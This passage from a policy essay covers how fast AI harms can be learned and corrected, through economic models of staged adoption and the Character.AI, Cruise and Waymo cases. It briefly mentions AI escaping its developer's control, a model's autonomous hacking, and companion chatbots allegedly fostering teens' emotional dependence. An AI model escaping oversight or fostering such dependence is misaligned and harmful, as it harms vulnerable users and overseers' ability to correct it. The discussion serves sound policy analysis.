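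Keeping AI easy to correct still requires enough prediction to tell which mistakes might be permanent. This takes less foresight than predicting all of a technology's effects. For example, one could predict that people would copy GPT-2's files without knowing what they would do with the model.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

People can also disagree about whether there is a mistake to correct, as with the widower and his chatbot. Collingridge wanted to give influence over such decisions to people who are normally left out of them. But Genus and Stirling find that he didn't say how to identify the people affected, or how to give them real influence against powerful interests.

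The proposals for AI differ on who would decide. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree on the limits among themselves. Parson would give more authority to technical experts, and admits that this moves power away from democratic bodies and raises questions about how companies could appeal. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, block a model. None of these arrangements gives an obvious role to workers such as claims assessors whose skills are disappearing.

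Including more people may also slow the response. In 1992 Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error requires co-ordination between groups that share power, "each having a veto". Vetoes favour caution before a model's release, because any one group can stop it, but after release they can make the model harder to withdraw. If a hospital, its insurer and the developer must all agree to withdraw a system, whichever depends on it most can keep it running.

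## Whether the harms of AI can be learned without releasing it

Withdrawing a model is easiest when nobody outside the company uses it yet, so developers and regulators would ideally find its harms before release. If they can, Collingridge's dilemma is much milder for AI than it was for the car. But some harms may appear only in use, and in that case withholding the model keeps it under control but doesn't reveal them. Economists have modelled both situations, and their advice differs mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

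### The value of waiting

The basic idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that someone who expects to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. Next year the farmland will be worth 10. There is a 0.3 probability that the forest contains something valuable, such as a medicinal plant, in which case it will be worth 20. Otherwise it will be worth 4. On average the forest will be worth 8.8, less than the farmland, so a planner who ignored the chance to learn what it contains would clear it if farming were worth any more than the forest this year.

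A planner who waits can clear the forest next year if it is worth 4 and keep it if it is worth 20. Clearing it now gives up that choice, which would lose the planner 10 with probability 0.3, or 3 on average. Farming therefore has to beat the forest by more than 3 this year to justify clearing it now. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, treats this extra requirement as a "shadow tax" on development. The tax equals the probability that people will regret the development multiplied by how much they will regret it, discounted to the present.

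The hurdle disappears if nobody will know more next year. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting has this kind of value only when it brings information. Waiting can also do permanent damage, as when governments postpone action on climate change and the planet keeps warming. The value of waiting may also be modest. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary considerations, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

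### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to do serious harm in the sectors that use it, which they call a disaster, and some of those sectors will then be unable to switch back. They suggest that secondary schools, for example, might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it was known to harm learning.

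Society begins with a probability μ that the disaster will ever happen. If it is going to happen, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Every year without a disaster is good news, so μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

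A sector should switch when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

Here *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the output of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector is stuck. The brackets contain everything it would then lose, which is the output of the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new one still produces.

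Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up. If the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, the formula implies that about 3% of sectors switch within 20 years without a disaster, and nearly 80% within 40. Acemoglu and Lensman estimate that full adoption takes about 40 years.

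If the new technology instead raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The better technology spreads more slowly because, in this model, the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, it is worth 500. The benefits grow faster too, but most of their value then lies so far in the future that a few years' delay loses little of it. The result depends on the damage being large. If the technology still did more good than harm after a disaster, faster growth could be a reason to adopt it sooner.

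Private firms switch too early in this model because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, social media companies might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and so be among the first to adopt it. A single tax on all AI use can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

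The decades in their example shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because they depend as much on the pace of learning as on the growth rate. A growth rate of 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate that the distant future dominates the calculation. If a disaster would arrive within 5 years on average instead of 20, learning would be faster, and the same formula would give full adoption sooner, after about 21 years at 2.6% growth.

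### Gans's case for learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about AI's harms at the same rate whether every sector uses AI or none does. They assume this mostly for simplicity, though they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully in use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning that doesn't depend on use "lab learning" and asks what happens if people have to use AI to discover its harms.

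His model has two periods. In the first, a regulator chooses what share of possible AI adoption to allow. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out in time for the second period equals that share, from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

Suppose AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, and with probability μ it also does harm *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the regulator can reverse adoption, full adoption yields *b* − μ*d* on average in the first period. In the second it yields (1 − μ)*b*, because the regulator withdraws AI if it proved harmful. Ignoring discounting, the total is positive when:

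μ < 2*b*/(*b* + *d*)

If nobody could learn anything, release would be justified only if the probability of harm, μ, were below *b*/*d*, the benefit divided by the harm. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 6, the chance to learn raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from about 17% to about 29%. A regulator who estimates that probability at 20% should therefore release the technology, even though the expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefit.

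When adoption is irreversible, Gans's results depend on the regulator's initial beliefs. An optimist who would have allowed full adoption now has a reason to hold some of it back, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A pessimist who would have allowed none may allow a little to learn about the harms. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* makes a related point about genetically modified organisms. Arrow and Fisher's argument for holding back can fail if only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

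The two models reach different conclusions about AI mainly because they differ on whether a regulator still learns when it allows no adoption. How much this difference matters depends on irreversibility.

### A two-period example

A simple example compares both kinds of learning. AI brings a benefit of 1 per period. With probability 0.2 it also does harm of 6 per period, for a net loss of 5. After one period, people can undo a share *r* of adoption, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). There is no discounting.

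Full release gives an average of 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.2 in the first period, and by the end of that period everyone knows whether AI is harmful. If it is harmless, with probability 0.8, people keep it and gain 1. If it is harmful, they withdraw what they can and lose 5 on the share 1 − *r* that remains. The second period is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 × (1 − *r*), or *r* − 0.2, so the total is *r* − 0.4.

Waiting has a payoff of 0 in the first period. If research reveals whether AI is harmful, people release it only if it is safe, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If research reveals nothing, releasing AI would still lose 0.2 on average, so people never release it and get 0.

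A trial covering 10% of adoption loses a tenth as much as full release in the first period, or 0.02. If the trial shows whether the technology is harmful, people expand a harmless one to everyone, which adds 0.8 on average. If the technology is harmful, part of the trial may be impossible to undo, which subtracts an average of 0.2 × 5 × 0.1 × (1 − *r*). The total is 0.68 + 0.1*r*.

| Choice | Nothing can be undone (*r* = 0) | Everything can be undone (*r* = 1) |
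|---|---|---|
| Full release | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wait, and research gives the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait, and research gives no answer | 0 | 0 |
| 10% trial that gives the answer | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 10% trial that gives no answer, then stop | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 10% trial that gives no answer, then full release | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Successful research is the best choice in both columns, but a successful trial comes close. If research might not settle the question, waiting is worth 0.8 times the chance that it does. To match a trial that is sure to give the answer, research then needs at least an 85% chance of success if nothing in the trial can be undone, and at least 97.5% if everything can. A small trial is therefore valuable mainly because it limits what people can lose while they learn the answer.

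The ranking also depends on the probability of harm, which in practice nobody knows. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.2, full release is worth 0.8 + 0.5*r*, while waiting for successful research is worth 0.9. Full release is then better than waiting if people can undo more than a fifth of it. Collingridge thought planners could not do this kind of calculation for a new technology, and a modest change in one guess can reverse the ranking.

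Reducing the harm makes the choice easier. If banks, schools and hospitals prepared well enough to cut the harm from 6 to 2, full release would be worth at least 1.2, even if nobody could undo any of it. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible and people learn by using AI, investing in harm reduction makes it less important to learn quickly, because mistakes do less damage.

### Harms that appear only at scale

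The successful trial in the table assumes that a tenth of users is enough to reveal the harm. Under Gans's assumption, a 10% trial would reveal a real harm only one time in ten. If the trial found nothing, the probability of harm would fall from 20% to only about 18%. Full release would still lose money on average, so the trial would have cost something without changing the decision.

If people can undo everything, a trial under Gans's assumption must cover more than a quarter of full adoption to beat doing nothing, and full release is better still. If they can undo nothing, even the best trial, covering 40%, loses 0.04 on average, so the regulator should not release the technology at all. This problem doesn't arise in Arrow and Fisher's forest example, because the planner learns the forest's value without cutting it down.

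If the harm appears only when everyone uses the technology, a 10% trial cannot find it. In that case, unless research succeeds, full release is worthwhile only if people can undo more than 40% of the harm. Officials may also take the trial's failure to find harm as evidence that there is none and go ahead with full release, which is the worst result in the right-hand column.

Gans's assumption is too pessimistic for harms that affect users one at a time. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 users has about a 95% chance of including at least one case, and 30,000 is only 0.03% of the users of a product with 100 million. Somebody still has to recognise that the chatbot caused the harm, which is hard when the harm looks like an ordinary illness or a failed exam.

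Other harms depend on how many people use the same system or on how others respond. A law firm that uses AI to write longer contracts saves its lawyers time, but if every firm does so, lawyers may spend that time reading one another's contracts. A trial in one firm would show only the benefit. Gans gives the example of education, where AI could make students' work harder to assess and so weaken their motivation, but could also give them new, personalised ways to learn. He thinks a laboratory can identify only the direct effects. Laboratory testing may therefore also keep a harmless system off the market if its benefits depend on teachers and students changing how they work.

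What a developer learns from early access also depends on who gets it. A developer that admits only hospitals and universities it has vetted will learn how honest people use its model but much less about fraud, because it has excluded the people most likely to commit fraud.

### What tests, trials and public use have revealed

Laboratory tests seem to work best for finding what a model can do by itself. OpenAI, for example, noticed Astra's hacking ability during development. Gans observes that societies already screen medicines and buildings before people use them, and that screening works when a product behaves in use much as it did in the test.

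Limited trials can reveal behaviour that appears over longer periods or on real tasks, as OpenAI's internal trial of its model for very long projects did. A laboratory can then look for that behaviour in the next model.

Harms like the fake recording in the Slovak election are revealed only through public use. A laboratory could have shown that software imitated voices well, but not that somebody would use it in that campaign or how far the recording would spread. One person with a motive was enough to cause this harm, without mass adoption. Instagram's effect on teenagers' mental health, which Meta's researchers found when teenagers were already using the app, is closer to a harm that emerges from wide use.

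These cases show that each method can find problems, but not how often it does. The first two come from one company's account of its own work, and a company has more reason to publicise problems it caught than those it missed. The economic models also assume that learning in the lab is harmless, which the break-in at Hugging Face contradicts.

### Models that allow both kinds of learning

In the *Technology Speed Limits* model, some side effects may appear only after both wide use and enough time, so neither a long laboratory study nor a brief public release would reveal them. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a technology can scale up in each period. In the example above, a regulator might allow 10% adoption in the first year and raise the cap later if the results were good.

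The case for a cap rests on the possibility that an AI company knows more about its technology than the regulator does, and that it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than the rest of society. Under a cap, the company can still go more slowly if it privately learns bad news. Because it is keener to expand than society would want, any caution it shows also benefits society. The paper proves that a well-chosen cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately learns, and that the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later. But it leaves open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

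Businesses that buy AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a pilot and waiting. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills a business gains from it are worth more than it costs. Faster progress in AI can make full deployment less attractive, because a system installed today may benefit from only part of the later improvement. For example, an installed system might capture 30% of next year's gains, while a business that waits and then buys gets all of them. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, considers only the profits of the business buying AI, so society may learn nothing about harm to anyone else from a pilot that is worthwhile in this model.

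Lessons from a pilot or a laboratory can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge that loses value as AI improves. If half its value survives each unit of progress, an eighth remains after three units. This loss complicates the two-period example, in which an answer found in the first period is still correct in the second. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive, so doing the research first isn't always best. But postponing it leaves people unprotected against hazards that arise before it is done.

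### Rivals and retraining

A company that discovers a harm in its laboratory also has to tell others about it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that finds a hazard and can publish the evidence or stay silent. A rival that sees the warning then decides whether to speed up its own research. Hurrying benefits the rival more if the first laboratory is far ahead, so a warning could backfire if the rival takes it as a sign of progress. The value of 0.8 for successful research rests on the assumption that people respond to bad news by holding back.

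*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models competition between AI companies. In its model, companies develop capabilities internally, and these become visible and create profits and risks only after a delay. Outsiders realistically would see new capabilities late, so regulators and rivals may be reacting to outdated information. The delay is less realistic for risk, since a company's internal models can do damage before any release.

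AI's effect on jobs is a reason for caution even if there is nothing left to learn about its harms. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose routine jobs to AI and need retraining. In the model, the speed of adoption does not change how many workers eventually lose their jobs, but the largest number displaced at any one time rises in proportion to it. If retraining programmes cannot keep up, some workers give up and leave the labour force for good.

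Firms in this model adopt AI faster than is best for society, because no firm bears the harm of the longer queue its redundancies create. Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, so Levy Yeyati recommends investing in retraining and then letting adoption accelerate. The model focuses on the transition and leaves out most of AI's productivity gains, so it can't show how the harms of the transition compare with all the benefits AI might bring. But it includes a harm missing from Gans's argument for rapid adoption. In Gans's model, each unit of AI does the same harm however quickly it arrives, and the regulator can use early adoption to find out whether to continue. In Levy Yeyati's model, the speed of adoption causes the harm, and withdrawing the software would not bring back the workers who had already given up.

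## How long it took for harms from released AI to produce rules

In Gans's model, a regulator who discovers that AI is harmful acts in the next period, but a period could be a month or a decade. Companion chatbots and driverless taxis give a rough measure of the delay. Companies opened a major companion chatbot and California's first driverless taxis to the public in 2022, and the first documented serious harm linked to each came in the autumn of 2023. Officials suspended the taxi company's permits within a month, while California's law on companion chatbots took effect more than two years after the first death.

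### Character.AI from launch to bankruptcy

On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021. Its website launched on 16 September 2022 and its mobile app on 23 May 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026).

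The earliest death in that complaint is that of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13 on 8 November 2023, nearly 14 months after the launch. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, brought the first wrongful-death suit against the company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), on 22 October 2024. Juliana's parents sued in September 2025, 22 months after her death. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled multiple family lawsuits early in 2026. No jury in those cases decided what part the chatbots had played.

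Character.AI announced new safety measures for minors when Garcia sued, including a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide helpline. Two Texas families sued that December, in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024). On 29 October 2025, the company went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, connects the decision to both the lawsuits and regulatory pressure. The limit took effect on 24 November, but the Kentucky complaint alleges that children could get around it with a false birthdate. Researchers working with the television programme *60 Minutes* logged in with a fake age after the company announced its changes.

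California's governor had signed Senate Bill 243, the state's companion-chatbot law, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. (A narrower New York law had taken effect two months earlier.)

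California's law took effect nearly 26 months after the first death. The first suit was filed about eleven and a half months after the death, the governor signed the law almost twelve months later, and another two and a half months passed before it took effect.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first chatbot-harm case from any state. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October (court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). However, Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

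The bankruptcy did not end the service either. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of over $32 million. The company, formed less than three weeks earlier, plans to keep the platform running. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

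### Driverless taxis from permit to suspension

California regulated driverless cars before the public could ride in them. Since September 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to get a permit before testing self-driving cars on public roads and to report collisions. Companies need further permits to remove the safety driver and to deploy the cars, and approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. In 2021, federal regulators also ordered companies to report crashes.

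Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after that and recalled 950 cars in November.

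| | Character.AI | Driverless taxis in California |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | September 2022 | February 2022 |
| First documented serious harm | November 2023, after 14 months | October 2023, after 20 months |
| First company change after the harm | October 2024, more than 11 months later | October 2023, 24 days later |
| First binding rule in California | January 2026, 26 months after the harm | September 2014, nine years before the harm |
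| Scale at the first company change | In mid-2024, reportedly a fifth of Google's request volume | About 950 cars |
| Scale when the rule took effect | More than 20 million monthly users | No public passengers |

The usage figures for Character.AI are rough because nobody had to report them. The figure of 20 million in Kentucky's complaint comes from a statistics website.

An Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber halted its tests at once, and the governor suspended them eight days later.

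### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is a better test of whether officials can act before anyone is hurt. On 11 November 2026 the DMV changed Waymo's permit to stop it "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a spokesman quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on one highway, and on another a Waymo had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the construction-site incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

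Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets, so the DMV had ended the dangerous use without stopping the rest of the service.

The regulator was only partly successful. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. The DMV said cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions, so officials had known about the fault but had not got it adequately fixed. By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

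Waymo's overall safety figures are nevertheless very good. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The comparison is Waymo's own, and it covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three fatalities over the same distance.

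The 82% figure is also an average over all those miles, so the ban doesn't contradict it. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be dangerous in freeway construction zones.

### Why officials moved faster on the taxis

Driverless car companies had to report collisions to the state, but Character.AI had no comparable duty to report conversations that turned to suicide. Officials and the public therefore relied on grieving parents to find the messages, hire lawyers and sue. California's chatbot law will require operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, but only from July 2027, almost five years after Character.AI opened.

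Reports are not always complete. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed it stopped before the taxi dragged the woman, though Cruise disputed this. Investigators still knew there was something to look for because the crash happened on a public street. They are less likely to learn of harm from a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, which happen in private.

The power to suspend mattered at least as much. The DMV could withdraw or narrow a permit and leave the company to argue afterwards. No American agency licensed companion chatbots, so a state that wanted to stop one had to persuade a court. Kentucky did have one quick power over Character.AI, which was to revoke its authority to do business in the state. The Secretary of State used it in October 2024 because the company had not filed an annual report. More than a year later, the attorney general was still suing over the company's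 service to Kentucky's children.

Crashes are also easier than suicides to attribute to a product. Cruise's car struck a particular woman at a recorded time, and engineers could reconstruct what its software had done, whereas suicide usually has several causes. Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that five in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. Among 2.1 million teenagers, there would be about 105 deaths even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be about ten more. Officials comparing annual totals would probably miss that increase, because it is no larger than the ordinary variation from year to year.

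Because the chats were saved, individual cases were much clearer than these totals. According to the complaints, Sewell was messaging a character in his last moments, and Juliana had told one that she was planning to write a suicide letter. This gave the families specific evidence to bring to court, though it doesn't prove that either child would otherwise have lived.

Finally, a passenger who loses a Waymo ride can take another car, but users of companion chatbots can become attached to a particular character. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters, according to his mother's complaint. His mother told a Senate committee that companies design chatbots to encourage this attachment, because to them "children’s emotional dependence means market dominance" (Garcia, 2025). Attachment makes a product harder to withdraw even when the company wants to,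 as OpenAI found when users objected to losing its model GPT-4o. With companion chatbots, attachment is also part of the alleged harm.

These differences fit Parson's view that risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology. But the lack of such requirements for chatbots was a legal choice, and legislators could have required reports and permits without knowing exactly how teenagers would respond.

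### Knowledge that doesn't reach a decision

People had some knowledge of the danger well before the first lawsuit. Kentucky alleges that safety concerns had led Google not to release Meena and LaMDA, chatbots that Character.AI's founders had worked on. In September 2023, two months before Juliana died, 54 attorneys general warned Congress that AI could exploit children in "innumerable ways". Their warning was too general to identify companion chatbots as the urgent case.

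Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that an organisation can hold the knowledge it needs and still fail to use it, because different people hold different parts and may not recognise the moral significance of what they know. If somebody does recognise it and speaks up, colleagues may discount the warning because it falls outside that person's job.

One of his examples is a data engineer who builds pricing software at an insurance company. The software matches customers' addresses with neighbourhood statistics, which in effect lets race influence prices. The engineer sees this as a way to improve predictions. The company's lawyers know that using race is often illegal but don't know how the software works. If the engineer raises the problem, a manager may turn it into a measurement task or pass it to the lawyers without the technical details that made it visible.

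Gogoll defines the size of the gap as:

*G* = 1 − |*U*|/|*R*|

Here |*R*| is the number of morally important connections in a decision, such as the one between the address data and race, and |*U*| is the number that the organisation can act on. His example has ten connections. Somebody has the facts needed to see six of them, people recognise three, and one gets enough attention to affect the decision. So |*U*| is 1, and the gap is 0.9.

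By his own numbers, fixing one cause alone would seem to narrow the gap slightly, although he says it brings no net improvement. If people recognised all six visible connections and colleagues still took up a third of what they heard, two would affect the decision and the gap would fall to 0.8. If colleagues instead took up all three connections that people already recognise, it would fall to 0.7. Most of the gap would remain in either case, and that is a more defensible claim.

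Gogoll writes about software companies, but the same obstacles can arise between a company and its regulators. The attorneys general say Character.AI assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. A flag may help a moderation team decide which account to review without showing legislators that a whole kind of product needs rules. The attorneys general also say the company gave bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given to the court, the states or its users.

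A duty to report crashes avoids much of this. An engineer doesn't have to decide whether a collision raises an ethical question, because the rule already covers it. The report also goes to an agency with the power to act.

Gogoll's theory also assumes that an organisation can fail in this way even when everyone in it means well. Kentucky makes the harsher accusation that the founders knew the risks and put growth first. Its complaint quotes Shazeer as saying that a startup can "just move faster" than a large company worried about its products. If Kentucky is right, Character.AI needed a reason to act on what it knew more than it needed better communication. However, the complaint is inconsistent about when the company began. It says the founders left Google and started it after a controversy over LaMDA in June 2022, but elsewhere dates the company to 2021.

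### What the two cases cannot prove

Two cases chosen for their contrast can't establish a typical response time for AI. They also can't show which difference mattered most, because the driverless taxis had several at once: mandatory reporting, a regulator that could suspend them, visible harm, and customers who weren't attached to the product. Cars also had licences and safety rules long before they could drive themselves, so California didn't have to invent the driving permit.

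An Italian case helps to separate these causes. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. Replika's users were attached to it and their conversations were private, but the authority already had the power to stop it and used that power nine months before Juliana's death. This suggests that the power to suspend a chatbot matters a good deal, though it is only one more case.

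The result also depends on the date from which the delay is measured. Google began testing self-driving cars on California's roads in 2009, with people behind the wheel, and the state's testing rules took effect five years later. If the delay is measured from those first tests, California took longer to regulate self-driving cars than to regulate Character.AI, which had been open for a little over three years when the chatbot law took effect. But the cars remained a small test fleet during those years, while Character.AI gained millions of users.

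A slow rollout can also do harm. If Waymo's 82% figure is right, some of the people hurt by human drivers in those years might have avoided injury if driverless cars had spread sooner.

### Lawsuits and company changes as adaptation

Measuring the time to a binding rule may make society look slower than it was. Character.AI changed its product when Garcia sued, more than 14 months before California's law took effect. Other companies may have changed theirs without being sued. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies had begun to revise their policies and practices to prepare for possible investigations. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Kathleen Farley of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress compares Character.AI's age checks to the film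 and video-game industries' voluntary ratings.

The age limit isn't strictly adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it, because it changes who can use the product. Their definition would cover a parent who learns to ask about chatbots, or a school counsellor who learns to recognise dependence on them. But an account of how soon society began to respond should still include the lawsuits and what they led companies to do.

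Counting the early changes shortens the interval from the first death to the first response from 26 months to just over 11. That is still far longer than the 22 days the DMV took to suspend Cruise, and the early changes were weaker. Minors could keep talking to the characters despite the pop-up, and a company can drop an age limit it adopted voluntarily. A lawsuit usually can't start until someone has been injured, whereas the DMV acted against Waymo without waiting for an injury.

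The sale of Character.AI has moved much faster. On 23 November 2026 the 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the proposed terms and to keep children's chats out of any sale. The judge required the company to reveal who was behind the secretive bidder, and it named the investment firm Octave Advisors. On 2 December the company announced that the buyer would not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. It didn't credit the attorneys general, but they had objected in a court that could refuse to approve the sale.

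## How much time passes before a new AI capability spreads

Whether a response comes too late depends partly on how quickly the danger spreads. California took 26 months after the first documented death to get a chatbot law, and during that time anyone with a phone could use Character.AI. Other dangerous capabilities are available to far fewer people at first. When an AI model first learns to break into computers by itself, only one or two companies may have it, which gives banks, hospitals and power companies some time to prepare before criminals get a model that is as good.

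Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an adaptation buffer. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner agrees that the danger is real and thinks each measure may be useful. But she expects any attempt to indefinitely stop such capabilities from spreading to fail, and to restrict people's freedom considerably.

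### Why restriction buys only time

Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, but once a developer reaches a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. By one estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

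Toner therefore separates policies aimed at the most advanced systems from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Export controls on chips may limit who can train the most advanced models, because training them takes a cluster of up to hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

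*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more developers afford to train a model to a given level, and the performance effect lets every developer get a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread. This lead helps defenders if the leaders share their best models with them, but defenders such as hospitals must also update their software to benefit.

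Costs alone would make the buffer fairly long. Suppose the cost of a capability falls tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's offer implies. A group with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the capability two years after the leader, and a group with a hundredth would take four years. To follow within six months, a group would need more than half the leader's budget, which few criminals have. The others can get the capability that soon only by stealing it, getting past a developer's safeguards, or waiting for a well-funded company to train a similar model and publish the weights. Publication ends the buffer for everyone that day, because nobody can recall the copies.

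Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping their newest models private for a while, as most leading companies already do. Researchers can start it sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. For example, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

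She doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats may arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about society's chances in that case. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Her argument also leaves out AI takeover. Societies have long experience of criminals getting better tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than people. A buffer is the time until other people get a capability, but a system that escapes its developer's control could do harm during that time, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

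### Preparing for an attack on a power grid

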